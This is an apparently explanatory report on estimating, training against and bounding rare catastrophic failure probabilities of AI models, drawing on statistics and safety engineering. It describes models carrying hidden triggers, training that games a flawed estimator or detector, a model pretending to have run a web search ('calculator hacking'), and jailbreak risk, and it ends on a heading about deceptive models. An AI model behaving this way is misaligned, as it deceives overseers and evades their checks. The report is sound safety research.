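The failure columns include only images that the classifier labels correctly without noise, which favors adversarial training. Across all images, the classifier trained on random noise labels about 93% correctly under weak noise, compared with 84% for the adversarially trained one. Under strong noise, the adversarially trained classifier does better, at about 80% compared with 66%. None of these failures is rare, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when random samples contain no failures.

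### A test on language models

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest test on trained language models. In standard reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes low-scoring answers less likely. As the model improves, it writes fewer bad answers, so training has fewer chances to suppress them directly. Zhao and colleagues therefore train a second model, called the proposal, to keep producing bad answers, and train the first model to make those answers less likely.

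Their method amounts to minimising an estimate. If μ is the total probability of the failing answers, then

∇ln μ = the average of ∇ln p(y) over failing answers y, drawn in proportion to their probability p(y).

The experiments use a softer version that favours low-scoring answers without a sharp cutoff. Working with the logarithm matters because the gradient of μ shrinks along with μ, while the gradient of ln μ need not, as long as the proposal keeps producing failures.

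In a small experiment, a model completed "This man is a" with up to two tokens. The completions were so short that Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability that the model would produce a word from a list of bad words. Under standard methods, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off. The new method lowered it much further, with almost no change in average reward.

They also tested chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. For the same number of training samples, their method gave a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of bad answers. They measured that frequency by counting the bad answers among at most 50,000 from each trained model, so the results provide little evidence about failures rarer than about one in 50,000. They also warn that the proposal may have little to learn from if the model rarely gives bad answers to begin with.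 Better-trained models are therefore likely to be harder to improve this way.

### Learning from failures that never happened

Activation extrapolation could provide a gradient even when no sample fails. In the three-neuron example, the estimate is the product of three frequencies, P₁P₂P₃, and

∇ln(P₁P₂P₃) = ∇ln P₁ + ∇ln P₂ + ∇ln P₃.

Training on documents that make a single neuron fire could make each neuron fire less often. But the neurons may also be useful, for example for recognising dates. If the estimate covered the rest of the network, training could do better by weakening the later step that turns their firing together into bad behaviour.

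QLD counts how many recombined activations fail, and a count has no useful gradient. Training on it would require a small change, replacing the count with a smooth score for how close each combination comes to failing. Training could then lower the risk from combinations whose two parts came from different, harmless inputs.

Latent adversarial training also needs no failing input, but it looks for the most harmful perturbation within a size limit, however unlikely it is. Suppose activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 in one direction and 2 in another. The model fails if they move 1 unit in the first direction or 8 in the second. With a size limit of 2, latent adversarial training would find only the first failure, which is ten standard deviations out and has a probability of about 10⁻²³, even though the second has a probability of about one in 30,000.

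Rescaling each direction by its standard deviation would fix this example. Even then, each step of adversarial training trains the model against only one perturbation per input, whereas an estimate adds up all the ways of failing, weighted by probability. This is an advantage only if the estimated probabilities are roughly right.

Some failures would be too unlikely to affect training even with a good estimate. The Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends a series of critical posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, who gives an example of the cryptographic trigger described earlier. In his example, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The estimated risk would be so small that the training signal would be indistinguishable from noise. Training on the logarithm of the estimate doesn't help if the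 model has other, more likely ways to fail, because those almost entirely determine the logarithm of the total risk.

Matolcsi is more hopeful about a version in which an attacker searches for input distributions with a high estimated risk, instead of individual failing inputs, and training lowers the estimate on each distribution. Matolcsi thinks this could be useful even with much simpler tools than those ARC hopes to build. But the attacker would have to describe a distribution of realistic inputs and guess that the model might misbehave on it, without having an example of it doing so.

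### Training a small network without samples

The direct evidence for training on a mechanistic estimate comes from a much simpler problem. Wu and colleagues trained a "student" network with eight neurons per hidden layer to imitate a random "teacher" network with 16. Both networks had four hidden layers and received Gaussian inputs. The aim was to minimise the average squared difference between their outputs.

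They treated the two networks as one larger network that receives the same input twice. Cumulant propagation then gave the means, variances and covariances of the outputs. For a teacher output A and a student output B, these determine the loss:

E[(A − B)²] = (E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

For comparison, another student was trained in the usual way on 36 random inputs per step, which took about as much computation as the mechanistic method. After 256 steps, both students had partly learned to imitate the teacher, but the mechanistic method was slightly less efficient.

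Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, their estimator has good guarantees only for random networks, and training makes the student less random. Second, sampling errors vary from step to step and tend to cancel, whereas the mechanistic estimate has a bias that can keep pushing the student in the same wrong direction.

The experiment shows that a network can learn from an estimate made without samples, but it involved no rare failure. Wu and colleagues also cite Fischer and colleagues (2022), who used a similar method to train small models on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues expect the main benefit to come when a dangerous event is so rare that ordinary training never samples it. Nobody has yet tested this on a trained language model, with either a mechanistic estimate or activation extrapolation.

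### When the estimate falls and the risk doesn't

Training a model to lower an estimate also favours models whose risk the estimator underestimates. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, each with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. On a logarithmic scale, the estimation errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The lowest of 100 draws is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen version will typically have an estimate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, even though it is no safer than the others.

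QLD's errors were roughly this size in Parulekar and Liu's tests. Averaging several runs wouldn't have removed them, because they barely changed from run to run.

If the versions really do differ in risk, choosing the lowest estimate does some good, but less than the estimate suggests. With the same estimator and a bell curve for the true risks as well, the typical results are:

| Standard deviation of true risk, in orders of magnitude | Apparent reduction in risk | Real reduction in risk |
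|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320-fold | None |
| 0.3 | 410-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 1 | 3,500-fold | 60-fold |

Estimates can be useful for training even if they are too inaccurate to support a safety claim, provided the factor by which they are too high or too low stays roughly constant while the model changes. If every estimate were 1,000 times too high, the ranking and the gradient of the logarithm would still be correct.

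Gradient descent could increase the estimator's error by changing the model so that the estimator's assumptions no longer hold. Suppose a model fails when two features occur together, and each occurs independently on one input in 10,000. An estimator that assumes independence correctly gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁸. Training then makes each feature ten times rarer but also makes them always occur together. The estimate falls to 10⁻¹⁰, while the true failure probability rises to 10⁻⁵.

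In a related experiment, training satisfied a flawed objective without making the model safer. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, trained a 600-million-parameter language model to make forecasts of its worst failures more accurate. The model had to keep a password secret, and the forecast used a small set of test prompts to predict the worst leak in a larger set. The simplest version of the training often made failures more predictable by making them more likely. When the same prompts always served as the test set, training improved the forecast by raising the risk on those prompts and leaving the risk on the others unchanged.

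They fixed the first problem by blocking changes that would increase the risk on any prompt, and the second by choosing a new random test set at every step. The squared error of the forecasts then fell about 60-fold on passwords the model hadn't trained on. Changing the test prompts prevents the model from exploiting one set, but it wouldn't correct a false assumption that the estimator makes for every set.

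Adversarial training has a milder version of the same problem, since it may protect a model only against the attacks used in training. But each failing input the search finds is a real failure, whereas an extrapolated estimate can rise or fall because of combinations that never occur.

Both approaches also depend on the catastrophe detector. If the detector flags a command that deletes a database but misses a script that deletes the records one by one, training may teach an agent to use the script. The estimate would then fall, however accurate the estimator is. In their larger tests, Zhao and colleagues used the same reward model to train the chat models and to count bad answers, so they couldn't tell from the count whether training had exploited the reward model's mistakes.

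The detector doesn't have to catch most failures, though. If it caught a random one in a million failures of every kind, the estimate would be a million times too low but would still fall in proportion to the true risk. A detector that catches 99% of failures but always misses one kind could be worse, because training wouldn't penalize that kind and might make it more common.

### Keeping a second estimator for the final check

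One remedy is to train with one estimator and check the result with a second that was not used in training. In the example with 100 equally risky versions, a second estimator whose errors are unrelated to the first's would typically estimate the chosen version's risk at about 10⁻⁶, which is correct.

This works less well if the two estimators' errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the second estimate will typically be 18 times too low, and with a correlation of 0.8, it will typically be 100 times too low. Estimators that share assumptions may well have correlated errors. QLD and GA-AMLS, for example, both use only the final activations and both assume that some parts of those activations are independent.

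The check also loses value each time the developer uses it to choose a model. Suppose ten versions with the same true risk reach the final check, and the developer releases the one with the lowest second estimate. Even if the second estimator's errors are unrelated to the first's, that estimate will typically be about 35 times too low. Hiding the second estimator from the training program doesn't prevent this, because the developer is still selecting for its errors.

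Adversarial search can check the estimate in a different way, because a real failing input doesn't depend on the estimator's assumptions. If the estimate is one in a billion and 100,000 random inputs include a failure, the estimate is almost certainly wrong. A failure found only by deliberate search is weaker evidence against the estimate, because that input may still be extremely unlikely under the original distribution. If neither random sampling nor search finds a failure, the developer still can't tell whether training made the model safer or only made the estimate less accurate.

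## When does an estimate become an upper bound that a safety claim can use?

An estimate becomes an upper bound when there is good reason to think the true probability is rarely or never higher. Random tests can provide that reason, but they can't support a bound below about three divided by the number of tests. Methods that give much smaller figures rely on an assumption instead of more tests, and the true probability may exceed the bound if that assumption is false.

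A point estimate can be far lower than an upper confidence limit for the same probability. For one request, Angell and colleagues estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 × 10⁻¹². Their 10,000 ordinary samples for that request, none of them harmful, support an upper confidence limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 60 million times higher. The two figures don't conflict, because the first is a best guess that may be too high or too low, while the second allows for the chance that the tester was lucky. A proof would be stronger than either, because it would show that the probability can't exceed some figure, regardless of how the samples turned out.

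### No failures in n trials

If a model fails with probability p, then n independent trials will all be clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when they had not yet seen a disastrous complication (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

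Requiring higher confidence raises the limit only modestly. With no failures, it is 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%. Failures also raise the limit, but it is still useful. At 95% confidence, it is 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten.

The 95% describes the procedure. If many testers used the rule, at most 5% of them would report a limit below the true probability. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that a particular model's true probability is below its reported limit, since that also depends on how likely the model was to be safe before testing.

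An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators recommend using 3/n as the frequency of some side effects that appeared only after a drug's trials, which can make those effects look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious 95% limits can lead to worse decisions later. For example, a model with 1,000 trials and no failures has an upper limit of 0.3%, while a model with ten failures in a million trials has an upper limit of 0.0017%. Choosing the model with the lower limit favors the one that was tested more, which may not be the safer one.

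### What a year of deployment requires

Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day, and its developer wants at most a 1% chance of any failure in a year. A year brings 3.65 × 10¹¹ queries, so the failure probability per query has to satisfy

1 − (1 − p)^(3.65 × 10¹¹) ≤ 0.01,

which gives p ≤ 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁴. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ clean trials. That is 300 years of the model's own traffic.

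The 300-year figure doesn't depend on the size of the deployment, because a 1% target always takes about 3/0.01 = 300 times as many clean trials as there are queries in the period it covers. A hospital system that handles 100 queries a day also needs 300 years' worth, but that is only about 11 million queries, which a developer might be able to run.

After a model is changed, the count of failure-free runs has to start again. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make this point about ordinary software, where fixing one bug can introduce another. The only way they see to become confident that a fix hasn't done this is to run the fixed program for a long time without failure. Adversarial training has the same drawback, since every round changes the model's weights.

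Repeated attempts to pass the test also weaken the limit. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a failure probability of exactly 3/n, and releases one that completes n trials without a failure. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The tester also has to recognise failures. If the catastrophe detector catches a random half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, the test puts no limit on the probability of that kind. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about whether the test could distinguish right answers from wrong ones mattered more than the number of trials.

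### Limits for some published counts

Many test results give only an observed rate, but the reader can often calculate the upper limit. Redwood's injury filter missed 2 of 2,447 injurious snippets, an observed rate of 0.08%. The 95% upper limit is 6.3/2,447, or 0.26%.

Angell and colleagues' results are harder to convert because they cover many requests. Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answers in 10,000 tries on each of about 257 of the 313 requests, so the upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer is 3 × 10⁻⁴ for each of these requests. But with 313 requests, up to about 16 could have true probabilities above that limit and still produce no harmful answers by chance. An upper limit that holds for all the requests with no harmful answers at once, with 95% confidence, is about 8.7 × 10⁻⁴.

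A pooled limit has to include the 56 requests that produced failures, and it applies only to the average over this set of requests. Pooling only the 2.57 million clean answers to the other requests does not justify a limit of about one in a million, because those requests were selected for having no failures, which made a clean total certain.

A developer's statement that a test found "no harmful outputs" supports an upper bound only if the developer also reports the number of trials, how it chose the inputs and whether the model has changed since the test. If a red team chose the inputs, the bound applies to the inputs that team would try.

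### Can importance sampling lower the limit?

Importance sampling can give a lower limit from the same number of runs if the tester can cap the importance weights. Let r be the share of the proposal's samples that fail, and let W be the largest weight that any failing case could have. The true failure probability μ is r times the average weight of those failures, so it can't exceed W × r. If n draws from the proposal produce no failures, the rule of three gives r ≤ 3/n, and therefore

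μ ≤ 3W/n.

In naive sampling, every weight is 1. A proposal gives a better guarantee only if W is below 1, so it must make every failing case more likely, including those nobody has thought of.

The earlier four-token proposal fails this test once unknown failures are possible. The known failures have a weight of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. But the proposal roughly halves the chance of an ordinary token in each of the four positions, so an unknown failure could have a weight of up to 1.98⁴, or about 15. The guaranteed upper bound is then 46/n, about 15 times the bound from naive sampling.

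Mixing in the original distribution caps the weights but doesn't improve on naive sampling. If a share α of the n draws comes from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 1/α, and the limit is 3/(αn). The tester could get the same limit from those αn draws alone.

Mixing at every token, as Angell and colleagues do, guarantees much less, because the caps for the T tokens of an answer multiply to α⁻ᵀ:

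| Original model's share at each token | Cap for 10 tokens | Cap for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,024 | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 90% | 2.9 | 8 × 10²² |
| 99% | 1.1 | 152 |

Someone who wants the cap should choose between the two models once per answer, which keeps it at 1/α however long the answer is.

Importance sampling gives a lower limit on the failure probability. Its estimate is never negative and is right on average, so it can be 20 or more times the true value at most 5% of the time. One-twentieth of the estimate is therefore a 95% lower limit, even if the proposal distribution misses some failures. No similar argument gives an upper limit, so an estimate of 10⁻¹² is weak evidence that a model is safe, even though an estimate of 10⁻³ would be strong evidence that it is dangerous.

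A tester can set an upper limit if they know something about all the failures. Suppose someone has proved that the model can fail only when the four tokens are in place. Every failure then has a weight of 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. A tester who sees 94 failures in 1,500 draws can report an upper limit of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, close to the true probability of 10⁻⁸. Naive sampling would need about 9 billion runs to do as well.

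### How many samples are enough?

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many draws an accurate estimate takes. Their answer is roughly e^D, where

D = the average of ln[ p(x) / (μ q(x)) ] over failing inputs x, as they occur under the original distribution p.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the proposal q matches the real distribution of failures. The rule works when the logarithms of the weights stay fairly close to their average. With far fewer than e^D draws, the estimate will probably be too low.

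In the four-token example, e^D is 16. Adding the unknown second kind of failure, with a probability of one in a million, raises e^D to about 10 million, compared with about 1 million for naive sampling. Yet 10,000 samples would usually look the same with or without the second kind of failure.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also proved that it is unsound to stop sampling once the variance calculated from the samples is small enough, as testers often do. For any chosen threshold, there is a sample size by which this check will probably pass, and that size is the same for every problem, however many samples the estimate needs to settle. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, but they also describe a case that defeats this check. The proposal distribution picks each of N cases with equal probability, and one of them has about half of the original probability. Until that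 case is drawn, all the weights are equal and the check finds no problem.

In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) replaced the approximate rule with an exact condition for a series of increasingly hard problems. The condition uses the importance weight of a failure, as it would occur in real use, divided by μ. The relative error shrinks to zero if and only if this ratio becomes negligible compared with the number of draws. For naive sampling, this means that the expected number of failures has to keep growing. In the example with two kinds of failure, the ratio is usually about 15 million, so even 15 million draws would be too few.

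Neither result lets a tester check coverage from the samples alone. Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that calculating D requires detailed knowledge of the distribution that importance sampling is meant to explore.

### What the other methods assume

The other methods reach small probabilities by assuming something about cases they haven't observed:

| Method | Assumption in place of more trials | What would make the estimate too low |
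|---|---|---|
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Two parts of the activations are independent | Both parts tend to be extreme on the same inputs |
| GA-AMLS | A fitted distribution holds far into the tail | Extreme activations are commoner than the fit predicts |
| Forecasts from the ten riskiest queries | The tail follows a straight line | The tail bends upwards, or the test lacks a risky kind of query |
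| Extrapolation from a less safe model | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line | Safety training left one kind of failure untouched |
| Cumulant propagation | The weights are random | Training created connections that the method drops |

Some of these methods come with theorems, but these apply only under the assumption. Parulekar and Liu note that an idealised version of splitting gives estimates that are correct on average, but for GA-AMLS this means only that they are correct on average for the fitted distribution.

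The guarantee that Wu and colleagues proved for the average random network limits how often cumulant propagation can make large errors on such networks, since at most 5% of them can have a squared error more than 20 times the average. But a trained network isn't a random draw, and it could be one of the exceptions.

A confidence interval around one of these estimates usually covers only the noise from sampling. The chance that the assumption is false can matter far more. Suppose a developer is 99% sure of the assumption behind an estimate of 10⁻⁹, and thinks the failure probability would be 10⁻⁴ if the assumption were false. The overall probability is then

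0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

Nearly all of the risk comes from the 1% doubt, so halving that doubt would nearly halve the risk, while making the estimate a thousand times smaller would change almost nothing. Strigini (2025) argues in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that such doubts deserve attention because costly analyses concluding that accidents are extremely unlikely so often turn out to be wrong.

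A track record could reduce the doubt. If a method's estimates were within a factor of ten of the true probability for all of 59 randomly chosen failures with known probabilities, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that the method is this accurate for at least 95% of similar failures. Multiplying a new estimate by ten would then give a reasonable upper limit, provided the new failure is similar to those tested. The failures with known probabilities are mostly single words or tokens, and it's far from obvious that an agent's decision to delete a database resembles them.

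### What engineers learned from aircraft and cars

Engineers ran into the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

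One proposed solution was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version is wrong once in a million runs, and their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together about three times in 10¹² runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. But Butler and Finelli calculate that, without assuming independence, the chance of failure in any given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

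Testing also can't easily confirm that versions fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together roughly once in 10 billion hours. If joint failures actually happened once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and would most likely see none. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment in which joint failures were common enough to count. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence predicted.

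Littlewood and Strigini explain why this happens even when the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot with an output filter. If the chatbot fails on one request in 1,000 and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000, the chance that both fail may be higher than one in a million, the product of the two rates, because a request in an obscure dialect might get past both.

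Another approach was to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate fell as engineers fixed its bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program that had gone from failing on 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six versions. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the engineers would have needed to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Each bug is harder to find than the one before because the common ones show up first. Adversarial training on randomly found failures would presumably slow down in the same way, although a deliberate search can reach some rare failures sooner.

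The same problem arose again with self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded that it would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how often these cars cause deaths and injuries. Existing test fleets would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far. The rule of three gives a figure at the lower end of that range. If human drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, a self-driving car would have to go 300 million miles without one to show that it is at least as safe.

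The lowest failure probability that anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence about it. Littlewood and Strigini meant this, and in 2011 they complained that people had credited them with a fixed limit instead, often 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. A trillion trials are feasible for a simple program that runs in a microsecond, but not for an agent that takes an hour per task.

### Starting from some confidence

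The rule of three ignores everything the tester knew before the first trial. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate seemed beforehand, and updates it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini show that this helps less than one might hope. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of getting through a further period t after a clean period t₀ is

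t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a clean year, the chance of another clean year is therefore 50%. To be 99% sure that the next year will be clean, the observer would need 99 clean years, compared with 300 under the rule of three.

A more confident prior gives a stronger conclusion, but then most of the conclusion comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that should have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but testers have only 1,000 hours. In the simplest version of their model, an observer who believes after the test that the system meets this target must have believed beforehand that it had an even chance of running for 999,000 hours without failing.

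Conservative Bayesian inference tries to use prior confidence without inventing details. The assessor states only the belief that they can defend, and the calculation then assumes the least favourable prior that fits it. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that a model's failure rate is practically zero and has no view about what it is otherwise. The least favourable prior gives the other 10% to a single failure rate, chosen to be low enough to survive the test and high enough to cause trouble afterwards. Let y be the chance that a model with this rate passes the test. If the deployment is as long as the test, the chance of a failure in deployment is

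0.1 × y(1 − y) / (0.9 + 0.1y).

This reaches its maximum of 2.6% when y is about 0.49. The test has therefore cut the maximum risk from 10% to 2.6%, far below the 50% for an observer with no opinion. To get below 1%, the assessor would have to start out about 96% sure. But if the deployment is 100 times as long as the test, the worst case is 9.5%, so the test has barely lowered the maximum risk.

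A post on a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, takes a similar view of Kalra and Paddock's problem. Nobody would build a self-driving car without precautions that justify some confidence in its safety, so the author and colleagues asked how much safe driving adds to that confidence. They found that strong claims remained hard to prove and depended heavily on the initial confidence.

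It's hard to say what would justify 90% confidence for a language model. One possible basis is the developer's record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for this case. If all n earlier products met the target, an observer with no other information should expect the next one to meet it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight give 90%. But this assumes that the new model resembles the old ones and that someone knows the old ones met the target. At these probabilities, finding that out means solving the original estimation problem for each earlier model.

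### Proofs and certificates

A proof can bound the failure probability without repeated trials, even if it doesn't rule out failure completely. In the four-token example, suppose someone proves that the model can fail only when two particular tokens are in place. Since each has a probability of 0.01, the failure probability is at most 0.01², or one in 10,000.

Sampling can then lower that bound. A proposal that puts each of the two tokens in place half the time gives every failure a weight of (0.01/0.5)², or 4 × 10⁻⁴. If 10,000 draws produce no failures, the limit is 3 × 4 × 10⁻⁴/10,000, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Without the proof, the same number of trials without a failure would give a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The partial proof caps the weights of failures that nobody has seen, which importance sampling does not do on its own.

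Randomised smoothing, a technique for image classifiers, combines sampling with proof in a different way. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one and outputs the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the most common label has a probability of at least P, then provably no change to the image smaller than σΦ⁻¹(P) can make a different label the most common. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

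The tester still has to estimate P by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, P is at least 1 − 6.9/100,000 with 99.9% confidence, and the certificate covers changes of up to 3.8σ. If 10 million copies all get the same label, it covers changes of up to 4.8σ. The certificate holds for every change within that distance, including the worst an attacker could choose. A failure probability over a stated input distribution gives no such protection. However, the certificate applies only to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original classifier.

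The idea is less suited to ruling out very rare failures in text. A simple version would hide each word of the prompt from the model with probability 0.9. If an attacker replaces r words, all the replacements are hidden with probability 0.9ʳ, so the attack can raise the failure probability by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ. That is 10 percentage points for one word and 41 for five. This guarantee can protect a majority vote, but it is too weak for a target of one in a billion. To meet that target against even one replaced word, the scheme would have to show each word with a probability of at most one in a billion.

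Formal verification would prove a property of the network itself for every input in some set, if the computation were feasible. Littlewood and Strigini raise two problems that proofs would still have even with unlimited computation. The first is that proofs can contain mistakes, although they expected better tools to make these much rarer. In 2011 they noted that nobody was counting how often "proved" properties of software turned out to be false.

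They consider the second problem more fundamental. A proof is about a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and the description may leave out something that matters. For example, someone might prove that an agent never issues a command to delete a file. The agent could still destroy the data by overwriting every file with zeros.

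## Does a low probability in testing carry over to deployment?

A low probability in testing carries over to deployment only if the failing inputs don't become much more likely there, and only for failures that the catastrophe detector recognises. Even if a tester knew a model's failure probability exactly, it would describe only one input distribution and one definition of failure, and real use may not match either.

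Hilton calls distribution shift the main reason to care about tiny probabilities. At a billion queries a day, a failure with a probability of 10⁻¹² would happen about once in three years, which many developers could accept. But the same failure can become far more common when the inputs change.

### How much can the risk rise?

Let p(x) be the probability of input x in testing and d(x) its probability in deployment. As before, F(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose deployment makes no failing input more than K times likelier than testing did, so that d(x) ≤ K·p(x) whenever F(x) = 1. Then

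deployment risk = Σ d(x) F(x) ≤ K · Σ p(x) F(x) = K × tested risk.

This bound holds however the rest of the traffic changes. With a tested risk of 10⁻¹² and a K of one million, the deployment risk is at most 10⁻⁶, or about 1,000 failures a day if there are a billion queries a day. To guarantee no more than one failure a day on average with the same K, the tested risk would have to be at most 10⁻¹⁵.

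But nobody knows K. It is the largest importance weight of any failing input, meaning the input's probability in deployment divided by its probability in testing, so finding it requires knowing which inputs fail. Small differences also multiply over a long prompt. If each token can be up to 10% more likely in deployment than in testing, given the tokens before it, this guarantees only that K is at most about a million for a 145-token prompt and 5 × 10²⁰ for a 500-token prompt.

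The bound is useless against an attacker who finds one failing prompt and sends nothing else. That prompt's probability in testing was at most the total tested risk of 10⁻¹², so the attacker has made it at least a trillion times more likely, and K is at least 10¹². The bound on deployment risk is then at least 1, which rules nothing out. If testing could never have produced the prompt, K is infinite.

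Most users aren't attackers, so a developer might instead treat deployment as a mixture. If a share η of queries comes from attackers who succeed with probability a, and the rest carry the tested risk, then

deployment risk = (1 − η) × 10⁻¹² + η × a.

If one query in 1,000 is an attack and 10% of attacks succeed, the risk per query is one in 10,000, which is 100 million times the tested figure. Lowering the tested risk further would barely change the risk in deployment.

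In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate jailbreak risk this way, with η as an explicit setting. They had one model attack Llama-3.1-8B over as many as 20 turns and estimated the success rate with a splitting method guided by a judge model's activations. Their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%. For a different style of attack, the error was about 42%, but it fell to 2.93% after they recalibrated the method on labelled examples of that style.

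An error of 42% is small compared with the uncertainty in η, the share of queries that come from attackers. Wang and colleagues multiply by an assumed value of η and acknowledge that they don't model how users behave. If η rose from one query in 1,000 to one in 10, the risk would rise 100-fold.

### What recorded traffic can show

Developers can measure how much ordinary use changes from one release to the next. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut off conversations with an earlier model after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the counts as forecasts and compared them with real use after the release.

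Most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated software and the real software. With a perfect simulation, changes in what users wrote would have made the forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most.

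When Williams and colleagues used public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predicted rates were off by a factor of only 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Ordinary changes in traffic therefore seem to alter the risk of fairly common failures by a small factor. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

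This is weak evidence about rare failures. A common failure usually has many different triggers, so changes in their frequencies partly cancel out, but a failure with a single trigger becomes 1,000 times more likely if that trigger becomes 1,000 times more common. Williams and colleagues also point out that a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, but this wouldn't help if a new ability creates failures that old prompts don't trigger.

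### Choosing a broader distribution

Testers can reduce K by giving more probability to inputs that are rare or absent in their data. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has suggested adding noise to the training inputs. With enough noise, every string becomes equally likely, so any failing input has some chance of appearing.

However, these distributions are unrealistic. Suppose a prompt that triggers a failure differs from a 500-token training prompt in five tokens. If the noise replaces each token with a random one 1% of the time, and the vocabulary has 48,262 tokens, the chance of making exactly those five changes is about 3 × 10⁻³⁶. If all 500-token strings are equally likely, the chance of drawing that prompt is about 10⁻²³⁴². Nearly everything else in these distributions is garbled text, and failures on garbled text could make up most of the estimate. ARC accepts this drawback but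 thinks that making a model safer on random inputs might still make it somewhat safer in practice.

Randomising only the details that testers are unsure of, as in Hilton's example of news from 2032, wastes much less probability. ARC also suggests having other AI systems alter training inputs or write new scenarios. As with a red team, testers can treat such a system as a distribution and estimate the probability of failure over everything it could write. The estimate will still miss any situation that the system would never produce.

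Hilton adds that testers might define a distribution they can't sample from, such as the set of inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. Nobody can find such an input in practice, but an estimator that works from the weights might still be able to use the definition. The hash-triggered model described earlier fails on one ordinary input in 10³⁰ and on every input in this set. However, testers would have to suspect that the hash matters before they could choose this set.

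An estimate over a broad distribution also doesn't predict how often users will see a failure, because that prediction would still require K. But the estimate can be used to compare models, or to show that a model fails more often than an honest one should.

### Would a deceptive model give itself away?

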